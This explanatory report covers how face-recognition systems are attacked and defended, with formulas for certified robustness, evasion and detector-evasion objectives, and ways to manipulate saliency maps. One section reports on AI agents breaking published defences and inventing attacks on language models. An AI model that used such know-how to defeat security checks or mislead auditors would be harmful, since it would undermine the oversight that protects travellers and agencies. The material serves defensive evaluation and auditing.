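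Testers use several attacks because a single attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists defended models that correctly classified between 38.8% and 53.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. One of them classified 48.4% correctly against 100 steps of projected gradient descent alone, but only 42.4% against AutoAttack.

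Even a small loss of accuracy could matter for a watchlist. NEC's reported miss rate on good mugshots is 0.06%. A defence that added one percentage point to that rate would make the system miss nearly 18 times as many listed people, even when nobody was attacking it.

### What researchers have tested on faces

The RobustBench models choose from fixed lists of labels, so their scores don't show how well a defended face-recognition model would perform. A table in the survey by Kilany and Mahfouz lists common defences and the images used to test them. Both examples of adversarial training were tested on images of objects or handwritten digits. Five of the six detectors and the one purification method were tested on faces, but the table lists only general attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, not attacks designed to beat the particular defence.

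A defended face-recognition model has to keep embeddings stable when images are manipulated, and the scores assumed in the morph example show how much movement it could tolerate. Two photographs of one person score 0.7, so their embeddings are about 46 degrees apart, and the threshold of 0.4 corresponds to about 66 degrees. An evader therefore has to turn the probe's embedding by at least 21 degrees to avoid a match. An impersonator whose embedding starts at a right angle to the target's has to turn it by at least 24 degrees to produce a match.

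Both attacks in this example would fail if a small pixel change could never turn the model's embedding by more than 20 degrees. Raising the threshold to 0.6, or about 53 degrees, would make impersonation harder, since it would then need a turn of at least 37 degrees, but evasion could succeed with a turn of only 8 degrees. A claim that a face-recognition system is "robust" therefore means little unless the tester states the threshold and whether the attacker was trying to evade a match or obtain one.

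Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Kilany and Mahfouz note that models made resistant to particular attacks remain vulnerable to others. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone wears a bold patch.

### Guarantees from random noise

A defended model that has resisted every known attack might still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing avoids this uncertainty by proving that no change below a certain small size can alter the answer. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

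A small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the vote can only change gradually. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The certified radius R is a limit on the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

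Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker with a radius of 1.16 spreads the change evenly, each value can move by only 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is about 0.76 of one grey level out of 255. With the same radius, the attacker could change 100 values by about 30 levels each and leave the rest unchanged.

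To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues considered all the models that would produce the same votes and found the one an attacker could mislead most easily. The boundary between that model's two answers is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. With 99% of noisy copies on the correct side, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. Since the standard deviation is 0.5, the attacker must move the image 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16 to reach the boundary and tie the vote. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's design, and the votes alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

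The noise protects against changes much smaller than itself, and it makes ordinary images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unmanipulated pictures. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 37% and 57%, and at 3.0 they were 12% and 44%.

The system can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from noisy copies. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives about 100,000 as the number of copies needed to certify a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the system can only conclude with that confidence that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius to at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. If a network took a thousandth of a second per copy, 100,000 copies would take 100 seconds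 for each traveller.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that cuts the time nearly tenfold by calculating how noise passes through a simplified, locally linear version of the model. On CIFAR-10, at the largest radius tested with uniform noise, the paper reports certified accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. That radius limits the sum of the changes to all pixels, so it isn't comparable with the radii above. The certificate depends on how closely the simplified model matches the real one, so it is weaker evidence than a proof that treats the network as a black box.

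An agency could apply smoothing to face recognition by asking whether each noisy copy matches a given reference photograph. This question has only two answers, so the same formula applies whoever is in the picture. But heavy noise can hide the details that distinguish similar people. The certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the image will not change the answer, so the system could certify a false match.

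### Guarantees against patches

Randomised smoothing protects poorly against a patch, because large changes to pixel values quickly exceed the certified radius. In the example image, a patch that covers 2% of the area and changes each value there by 100 levels has a total size of about 21.5, more than 18 times the certified radius of 1.16.

Certified patch defences instead assume that the attacker can control only a limited part of the image. One design classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately and counts each result as a vote. An image 224 pixels wide could have 224 overlapping bands, each 19 pixels wide, with bands that pass the right edge continuing from the left. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands.

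At worst, the patch makes all 50 of those bands switch from the right answer to the same wrong one, which reduces the right answer's lead by 100 votes. If the lead was more than 100, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. However, the model has to classify 224 partial images, each missing most of the face.

Another defence covers different parts of the picture with blank masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the model gives the right answer for the clean picture under every pair of masks, a suitable decision rule can guarantee that answer when a patch is present. With 36 masks, this means checking 666 combinations, including each mask alone. The model must still recognise the person with two parts of the face covered.

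Both guarantees fail if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, or if the attacker uses several patches and the defender planned for one. Eyeglass frames stretch across the face and would touch most vertical bands. They would touch fewer horizontal bands, but make-up or face paint could cover most bands in either direction. These defences therefore seem better suited to countering a small sticker on a vehicle than to protecting a watchlist search for a person who can alter much of their face.

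### Cleaning and screening images

Purification is meant to remove an adversarial pattern before the image reaches the recognition model. The simpler methods that Kilany and Mahfouz list include cropping, rescaling and JPEG compression. These methods need little computation and don't require a new recognition model, but they also remove real detail. The earlier tests with flips and colour shifts suggest that they tend to work best on fragile patterns that would not have transferred to another model anyway.

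A defender can clean a manipulated image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. In this method, called purification, the defender adds enough noise to drown out the adversarial pattern, and the model then removes the noise. Part of the attack survives if the defender adds too little noise. Adding too much destroys details that the model must then fill in, and the resulting face may look realistic but no longer belong to the same person.

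A defender can combine a diffusion model with randomised smoothing to get a guarantee that purification alone doesn't provide. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before the classifier sees it, so the classifier doesn't have to handle the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes tests of this approach on 250 ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 samples used to calculate each certified radius. Taking a majority vote over five cleaning runs improved the certified accuracy but multiplied the computation required.

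A purified face can also create problems as evidence because the generator may have added details that the camera never recorded. An analyst who sees only the purified version could mistake those details for real features. An agency would need to keep the original image and record which version produced the match.

Detectors try to identify manipulated images without changing them. Some are separate networks trained on genuine and altered pictures, while others look for unusual activity inside the recognition model. A system by Debayan Deb and colleagues, which Kilany and Mahfouz include in their survey, combines a detector with a purifier. The purifier cleans only the images that the detector flags, which avoids the additional false non-matches caused by altering genuine photographs.

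An attacker who knows about a detector can try to mislead it along with the recognition model. For evasion, with D(x + δ) as the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can minimise

s(φ(x + δ), φ(r)) + λD(x + δ)

An attacker can adjust an image's similarity to a reference photograph while also trying to avoid detection, and can choose how much weight to give the second aim. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples. A detector that catches nearly every image made by an old attack may therefore miss images designed to evade it. It must also very rarely flag genuine images, because they will make up most of what an agency receives.

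### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many defences appeared strong because they stopped the attacker's gradient calculation from working, although misleading images still existed. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before recognition. Values of 0.53 and 0.531 both become 0.5, so in the gradient calculation, a tiny change appears to have no effect.

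Rounding pixel values to one decimal place can enlarge a change to an image. If an attacker changes a value from 0.53 to 0.56, the rounded value goes from 0.5 to 0.6, so a change of 0.03 becomes one of 0.1. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient using a smooth approximation of it, then test the resulting image on the real system. Other defences add randomness to make the gradient unreliable, but attackers can often overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

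In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. The original tests of these defences had mainly shown that standard attacks could not find the misleading images.

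*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later research found ineffective. RobustBench lists several models that classify about 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but less than 2% under attack. One defence scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but 7.4% under a stronger combination. AutoAttack can therefore expose a weak defence, but a good score against it doesn't prove that a defence is strong.

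A fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs against that defence after studying it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same argument about language models and criticises tests that reuse fixed sets of old attacks. It helps an agency buying a face-recognition system to know who designed the attacks, how much they knew about the defence, and how long they spent trying to break it.

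### AI agents that break defences

AI agents can now do some of the work of breaking a defence, which used to require an expert to read the code and write an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defence's source code and 1,000 images, which the agent must alter within a set limit. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as clear exercises. In the main count, an attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

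The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defence implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real implementations, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those models are now old, so current agents can probably break more.

Agents failed to break some implementations because the code was difficult to use. In the earlier version of the study, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks. Agents also failed to recognise some obfuscated gradients, which an expert might have noticed. At the time, each attempt cost about $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

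Agents can also invent new attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and it recommends this kind of automated search as a minimum test for new defences. Those results don't establish how well agents can attack face recognition. But vendors could use agents to test their defences before release, and an adversary with a copy of the defended system could use agents to search for ways around its defences.

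### Detecting masks, photographs and screens

A person can deceive a face-recognition system without altering the digital image, for example by holding a printed photograph of another face up to the camera. Presentation-attack detection, often called liveness detection, looks for signs of a fake, such as paper texture, a screen's pixel grid or the edge of a mask. Some systems add a depth sensor, which can expose a flat photograph, or an infrared camera, because skin and silicone can reflect infrared light differently. Others ask the person to blink or turn their head.

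Testers measure how often a detector accepts an attack as genuine and how often it rejects a real person. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, requires separate results for each kind of artefact because an average can hide complete failure against one kind. A detector that stops all of 900 printed photographs and none of 100 silicone masks catches 90% of attacks overall, even though an attacker could get past it by wearing a mask.

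The number of attempts also limits what a test can show. If a detector stops one kind of mask in all 150 attempts, the true success rate for that mask could still be as high as about 2%, with 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the masks tested, and a better-made mask might succeed much more often.

NIST's 2023 evaluation tested 82 software detectors from 45 developers on nine kinds of presentation attack. Some worked well on two or three kinds, but none detected all nine. This is consistent with the T-shirt tests, in which general detectors performed poorly and a check designed for shirts did much better. An agency therefore needs test results for the artefacts it expects, obtained with the type of camera it uses.

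Evasion is harder to guard against than impersonation. A passport gate can stay closed until it detects an uncovered, live face, but a street camera has no way to make people remove a medical mask or turn towards it. Many people cover their faces for ordinary reasons, so if the system raised an alert for every covered face, officers would spend most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

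### Images injected behind the camera

In an injection attack, someone replaces the camera's output with another image or video before it reaches the recognition system. The replacement might be a recording or a generated face. A presentation-attack detector may miss it because no mask, paper or screen is in front of the camera.

Injection gives the attacker control over individual pixels, so faint patterns that are impractical at a staffed border may work in an online application. The risk is highest when the applicant owns the phone or computer that takes the picture. At a border gate, an attacker would need to tamper with the agency's own equipment, which is more plausible for an insider than for a traveller.

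To detect injection, a system has to check where the image came from as well as what it shows. A trusted camera can attach a digital signature, which lets the receiving system detect any later change to the file. The software can also look for signs of a simulated camera, or flash random colours on the screen and check that the face reflects them at the right moment. An earlier recording should fail the colour test, but a fast enough image generator might imitate the reflections.

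A valid signature shows that a particular device sent the file and that nobody changed it afterwards. It doesn't show that the device was trustworthy or that the face was real, because someone could hold a photograph in front of a trusted camera. An online identity check therefore needs both injection detection and presentation-attack detection. Neither helps much with propaganda pictures, because the people who publish them choose the camera and have no reason to sign the files.

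### Comparing the defences

The table compares what each defence covers when it works as intended. A guarantee applies only to changes within the stated limit, and only to images for which the system has calculated one.

| Defence | Attack covered | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small pixel changes like those used in training | None | Slower training and lower ordinary accuracy |
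| Randomised smoothing | Any change below a calculated total size | Mathematical, with a small chance of statistical error | Thousands of model runs per image and lower accuracy |
| Certified patch defence | A patch up to an assumed size | Mathematical | Hundreds of model runs, each with part of the image hidden |
| Purification | Patterns that compression or a generator can remove | None, unless combined with smoothing | Lost or invented facial detail |
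| Adversarial-image detector | Altered images resembling those in its tests | None | False flags on genuine images |
| Presentation-attack detection | Masks, printed faces and screens | None | Rejected travellers and sometimes extra sensors |
| Injection detection | Files substituted after or instead of capture | A signature can prove that a file is unchanged, if the device and its key are secure | Trusted cameras and control over the applicant's device |

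## Human reviewers and additional evidence of identity

Human reviewers can correct only the matches that a face-recognition system reports. Agencies often answer concerns about manipulation by saying that a person checks every match before anyone acts on it, but this doesn't help when a listed traveller evades the system, because no alert appears and nobody compares the faces. Make-up, altered pixels or a model changed to hide one person could each keep a traveller from being seen by even a perfect reviewer. If the search always returns a candidate list, a patient reviewer may still find the right person further down.

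Reviewers are more likely to catch impersonation. An attacker with access to the pixels or the weights can make software match two people who look nothing alike, as Zehavi's team did with Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, but almost any reviewer would reject that match. Accidental false matches are harder to reject, because a search of a large gallery tends to find strangers who resemble the person in the probe. An attacker who expects a human check would therefore do better to choose a victim who looks similar. Officers also miss many morphs, and they can't spot an innocent person's photograph filed under a suspect's name, because the faces match.

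### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Most people recognise their friends easily, but they make many mistakes when they compare pictures of strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits. The task was easier than real work in some ways, since the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to pick each wrong one from a small, varied group.

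Reviewing the results of a face search is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed students a passport photograph and eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million images. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the same person, taken almost ten years before on average for adults. The researchers shuffled the candidates, so their order gave no help. With adult faces, the students were right only 45.1% of the time, while always answering "not here" would have scored 50%. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than untrained people, but seven specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A modern algorithm would probably score the true match much higher than the other candidates.

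Two later studies included super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) used 20 difficult pairs of photographs and gave everyone except the students three months to compare them. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used 20 pairs from an international test for forensic laboratories. Its 106 novices included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

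Both teams measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a pair of images showing the same person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two different people.

| Group | Phillips and colleagues (median) | Towler and colleagues (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Face reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 0.87 | – |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.88 |
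| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | – |
| Untrained people | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Algorithms | 0.68 to 0.96 (four tested) | 0.88 (ten tested) |
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as a group | – | 0.97 |

A job title does not guarantee skill. In the 2018 study, every group of face specialists included at least one person who did worse than the median student. Agencies could gain a lot by testing applicants before hiring them, as the Sydney researchers also recommended.

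Super-recognisers may also be overconfident. In the 2023 test, nearly a third of their errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, while the examiners made none. The 2018 study found no such difference. Towler and colleagues suggest using super-recognisers where speed matters and the main danger is missing a suspect, and examiners where a mistake could send someone to prison.

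### What specialists can tell from one feature

Specialists sometimes need to see very little of a face to decide whose it is. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, a study for NIST, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested 27 specialists from US federal agencies. In each of 24 trials, a specialist saw photographs of two similar-looking people and a fully covered third photograph of one of them. The specialist uncovered one feature at a time, such as the ears or nose, until ready to say which person it was. The scoring penalised wrong answers and every feature uncovered after the first.

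The specialists were right about 90% of the time after uncovering only one or two features, according to the magazine Nautilus. Those who could choose what to uncover stopped after one feature in 76% of trials, and they strongly preferred ears. When only the ears were visible, specialists were right 93% of the time. They were about as accurate when only the forehead was visible, but such trials were rare.

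Hahn and colleagues caution that these results don't reflect real-world accuracy. The hidden face always belonged to one of the two people, so guessing would have scored 50%, whereas most people who trigger a watchlist alert are not on the list. The photographs came from one collection, mostly of white and East Asian people, and the test used no security-camera footage. Still, the result suggests that a specialist, if asked to examine the images, could sometimes recognise a person whose glasses or make-up had misled the software.

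### Combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's

In the 2018 study, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores produced the most accurate results. The median ROC-AUC for these pairings was a perfect 1.0, higher than for pairs of examiners. NIST noted at the time that real forensic casework did not combine examiners and AI in this way.

Averaging helps most when the two judges make different mistakes. In the 2023 test, the algorithms tended to give lower similarity scores to the pairs of different people that humans found most alike. If this pattern holds, a person would be a very useful check on false matches, but the test included only seven such pairs. A later study with 16 pairs and one algorithm found a weak tendency in the opposite direction, but the result was inconclusive.

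In these averaging experiments, the person and the algorithm assessed the photographs separately, whereas an officer responding to an alert already knows the software's result.

### How the software's answer influences reviewers

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw a label on each pair with a computer's or another person's supposed judgment of whether the faces matched. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to the truth.

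Volunteers wrongly judged two different people to be the same person 25% of the time when the faces were labelled "same person", 17% when they were labelled "different people" and 19% when there was no label. The labels changed how much similarity people required before they called two faces a match, much like moving a system's threshold, but didn't make them worse at telling faces apart. Labels had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted human judgement.

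Those labels were often wrong, so Mueller, Hancock and colleagues used the real output of an accurate algorithm in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). Only 16 of their 160 pairs showed different people. One group of Londoners saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the group without scores became more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on the rare mismatches. People who saw the scores were more careful when a score was close to the threshold.

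Participants in that experiment judged each pair once before seeing the algorithm's answer. Even these first judgements drifted towards "match" in the group that saw only the verdicts. Asking officers to record their own opinion first would therefore not fully protect them from the software's influence.

Reviewers can also trust the software too little. In one test, the algorithm was right about every pair, and the participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests, yet nobody got a perfect score with its help. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people with an accurate aid did better than they had without it but worse than the aid alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions. They also often failed to correct its errors, even on the pairs that people normally find easiest.

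### Rare targets and floods of false alerts

People tend to miss things they seldom see. In a study by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues cite, participants missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Impostors are much rarer than that at a real border, so *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, argues that laboratory tests probably underestimate the problem. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance.

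The job affects which mistake becomes more common. An officer at a passport desk may let an impostor through because nearly every traveller is genuine, while an officer reviewing watchlist alerts may dismiss the real suspect because nearly every match is false. In the fake-document study, participants made more errors on genuine matches when these were rare, which supports the second possibility.

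An adversary could make this worse by causing many false alerts, for instance by placing invented faces in the gallery. In the earlier border example, reviewing the 48 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones at 30 seconds each would take nearly nine hours of staff time. With 5,000 false alerts, the review would take 42 hours. If officers still had only nine hours, they could spend about six seconds on each alert.

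Training would help reviewers less if they had less time. In tests that Towler's team describes, forensic examiners beat students when they had 30 seconds to compare two faces, but not when they had only two seconds. Super-recognisers were highly accurate after two seconds. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites studies in which people became worse at noticing mismatched faces under time pressure and over a long session.

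If haste and the rarity of real suspects led officers to dismiss 50% of them instead of 25%, officers would catch 24 of the 48 instead of 36. If officers wrongly confirmed 14% of false alerts, as the Sydney officers did with wrong photographs, the number of innocent people they stopped would rise from 140 to 700. These figures are illustrations based on laboratory error rates, and no public account describes such an attack. An agency could limit the damage by grouping alerts by gallery entry, so that officers could quickly suspend a photograph that suddenly matched hundreds of people.

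### What other evidence can add

Fingerprints and iris scans don't depend on a person's face, so a mask, a morph or a corrupted face-recognition model doesn't affect them. But they can identify a suspect only if the agency already has that suspect's fingerprints or iris scans on file, and a street camera can't collect fingerprints.

Human fingerprint checks also have limits. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) explain in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* that when most pairs match, people more often mistake prints from two different people for a match.

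A passport gives the officer a name and date of birth to search, which works even if the agency has no photograph of the suspect. It doesn't help if the traveller is using an accomplice's genuine passport. Travel records can clear somebody who was in another country when a camera supposedly recorded them, but the records may be wrong if the suspect travelled under another name or crossed a border unofficially.

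A second face matcher from another vendor can expose a fault in the first. If somebody altered one model to hide a suspect, an unaltered model should still find that person.

### When two checks fail together

Suppose an agency runs two checks on every traveller, and each misses 5% of listed people and raises a false alert on 0.1% of everyone else. If the errors are independent, the chance that both checks miss a listed person is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. The agency achieves this lower miss rate only if it acts when either check reports a match.

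| Rule | Listed people missed | False alerts per million travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | About 1,000 |
| Alert if either check matches | 0.25% | About 2,000 |
| Alert only if both checks match | 9.75% | About 1 |

An agency that takes fingerprints only to confirm a face match uses the rule in the last row. This protects innocent people very well, but it makes evasion easier, because a suspect needs to get past only one check.

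Shared training data can remove most of the benefit of a second face matcher. Suppose two matchers both miss the same 4% of listed people because they were trained on the same photographs, which included few faces like those people's. Each matcher also misses another 1% for unrelated reasons, so each misses 5% in total. Both matchers miss slightly more than 4% of listed people, about 16 times the 0.25% that both would miss if their errors were independent.

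Towler's team saw something similar with algorithms, which gained little from being combined. They attribute this to the algorithms' similar designs, training methods and training photographs. ArcFace, whose scores were among the least similar to the others', helped most in combination.

A second matcher offers little protection against errors in a gallery that both matchers use. If the only photograph under a suspect's name shows somebody else, even two excellent matchers will both miss the suspect nearly every time. Fingerprints could fail in the same way if an impostor supplied both the photograph and the prints at enrolment.

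Tests on ordinary photographs can also overstate how independent two matchers are under attack. The two may seldom make the same accidental errors, but an attacker can look for an altered image that fools both.

### A reported misidentification in Minneapolis

A wrong match can have consequences before anyone looks for other evidence. Mother Jones (2026) reports the account of Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American Uber driver who became a US citizen in 2016. On 7 January 2026, about a dozen immigration agents approached his car at Minneapolis airport and demanded proof of citizenship. Abdullahi refused, believing they were singling him out because of his race, and began filming.

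An agent scanned Abdullahi's face with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches passport, visa and border photographs held by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He said the app returned the profile of somebody called "Ali". Agents tried to scan him again, could not confirm who he was and eventually left. DHS declined to answer questions about his experience.

The case involved immigration enforcement, not counter-terrorism, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had manipulated the app. The video shows an agent scanning Abdullahi, but the claim that the app matched him wrongly is his own. A single case can't establish an error rate, and DHS has not published one. The department describes the app as a lawful tool that supports accurate identification.

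If Abdullahi's account is right, a false match prolonged an armed confrontation with a citizen who had no way to inspect or correct the result. He had a phone, a crowd of witnesses and the confidence to argue. Someone without those might have found it much harder to persuade the agents that the app was wrong.

More evidence could have established his identity sooner, but he would have had to give it to the agency that was questioning him. Mobile Fortify can also collect fingerprints and iris scans. According to court filings cited by Mother Jones, DHS keeps all biometric information collected with the app, including that of US citizens, for 15 years.

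## Why auditability matters and what an audit can establish

A face search is auditable when an independent person can establish which model, gallery, threshold and image produced a result, reproduce that result by repeating the search, and show that nobody has altered any of the four since. An agency that can't do this is unlikely to be able to tell a manipulated result from an ordinary mistake. If it discovers a corrupted model, it also can't work out when that model went into use or which searches to repeat.

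Suppose a camera flags a traveller in March, and the traveller disputes the match in September. By then the vendor may have updated the model twice and the agency may have added 3,000 people to the gallery. Searching the old photograph on the current system would test the September system, not the one that raised the alert. The auditor needs the March versions of the model and gallery, or a reliable way to rebuild them.

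Even with the right versions, the scores may differ slightly. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order. A rerun might give 0.4003 where the original gave 0.3998, which would change the verdict if the threshold were 0.4. The auditor should therefore check whether the scores agree within a stated tolerance instead of only comparing the verdicts. A successful rerun confirms that the records are accurate, but not that the match was right, because a model with a backdoor will produce the same wrong match again.

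### The records an auditor needs

Each kind of record can expose some manipulations and miss others.

| Record | What it should contain | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of training and gallery images | Who supplied and labelled each image, and when | Poisoned training images and substituted reference photographs | A false picture from a trusted source |
| Signed model file | A digital fingerprint of the file and the publisher's signature | A model that somebody altered or swapped after release | A fault already present at signing |
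| Change log | Every change to the model, threshold or gallery, and who made it | A deleted watchlist entry or a briefly raised threshold | Changes made through a stolen account |
| Query log | The time, user, image, scores and candidates for each search | Repeated probing and unauthorised searches | Attacks designed on a different model |
| Test results | Results for each person and each model version | An update that fails on particular people | People and triggers outside the test |

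The change log matters because some manipulation leaves no trace in the current settings. An insider could raise the threshold for the hour when an accomplice crosses the border and then restore it, and someone who inspected the settings the next day would find nothing wrong.

Query logs are most useful for detecting attackers who experiment on the agency's own system. An account that submits 10,000 slightly different versions of one picture, as the designers of the grey patch did with an open model, would stand out. The 100 comparisons that Kim and colleagues needed against Amazon's service would be much easier to overlook.

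An insider with enough access could alter the logs too. A common protection is to link each record to the previous one:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i, and the hash function H calculates its fingerprint, hᵢ. Changing record 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the agency should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body, such as a court. The court learns nothing about the searches, but the insider can no longer rewrite records from before the last deposit without detection.

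### Why accuracy tests miss a targeted fault

Suppose somebody has altered a model to hide one person out of 100,000. A random test of 10,000 people has a 10% chance of including that person. At NEC's reported miss rate of 0.06%, a tester who searched for each of the 10,000 people once would expect about six misses. If the test included the hidden person, the expected number would rise to about seven, and accuracy would fall from 99.94% to 99.93%. That one extra miss is smaller than the normal variation between samples, which is two or three misses.

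Repeating the test monthly with a new random sample would raise the chance of including the person at least once in a year to 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. But the tester would see only one extra miss, and would have to investigate each miss to discover that this person's other photographs also fail.

Random tests are much better at finding faults that affect many people. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a government-sponsored test in which some systems built on older, nonproprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but about 76% of darker-skinned ones. A random sample of a few hundred people would reveal a gap that large if the tester reported the groups separately.

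To find a fault aimed at one person, the auditor has to test the people an adversary would want to hide. Comparing each listed person's stored photographs with one another, as suggested earlier for a suspect model, can also indicate whether the fault is in the photographs or the model. If one of a person's five photographs shows somebody else, only the four pairs that include it should fail to match, whereas a model altered to hide the person should fail on nearly all ten pairs. If the auditor then runs the same pairs through another vendor's model and they match, the fault is probably in the first model.

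For 1,000 listed people with five photographs each, this takes 10,000 comparisons, a small job for a computer. The agency could repeat it after every update and every addition to the list. It should also check that the file it has installed is the one that passed the test. A vendor's good score in a NIST evaluation applies to the version the vendor submitted, and only a matching file fingerprint shows that the agency is running the same version.

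Scanning the model's weights could add evidence, though TrojAI's detectors gave only probabilities and often did poorly on unfamiliar models. Auditors can compare the photographs without a theory of how an attacker altered the model, but they need access to the watchlist, which an agency will restrict.

### Explanations that can mislead an auditor

An auditor may also want to know why a model gave a particular answer. A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it seems to affect the output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel xᵢ,

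|∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the model's score. This is the size of the slope that an attacker uses to design an adversarial example. In IARPA's hypothetical model that labels soldiers with a certain patch as civilians, a map might highlight the patch and reveal the trigger.

Some saliency maps depend little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Some kinds of map hardly changed, even though the network had lost everything it had learned. These maps resembled the output of a program that traces edges in the picture.

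Somebody who controls the image can also choose what the map highlights. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues looked for a faint change δ that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the map, h_target is the map the attacker wants, g is the model's output, and γ sets how strongly the search penalises changes to that output. The altered pictures looked the same to a person and received almost the same output, but their maps took on the chosen pattern. One map spelled out a message that it had been manipulated.

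A dishonest vendor could alter the model instead, so that its maps mislead the auditor on ordinary pictures. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this to standard image classifiers, with little loss of accuracy, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. A toy model shows how it can work:

score = 3p + 50(a − b)

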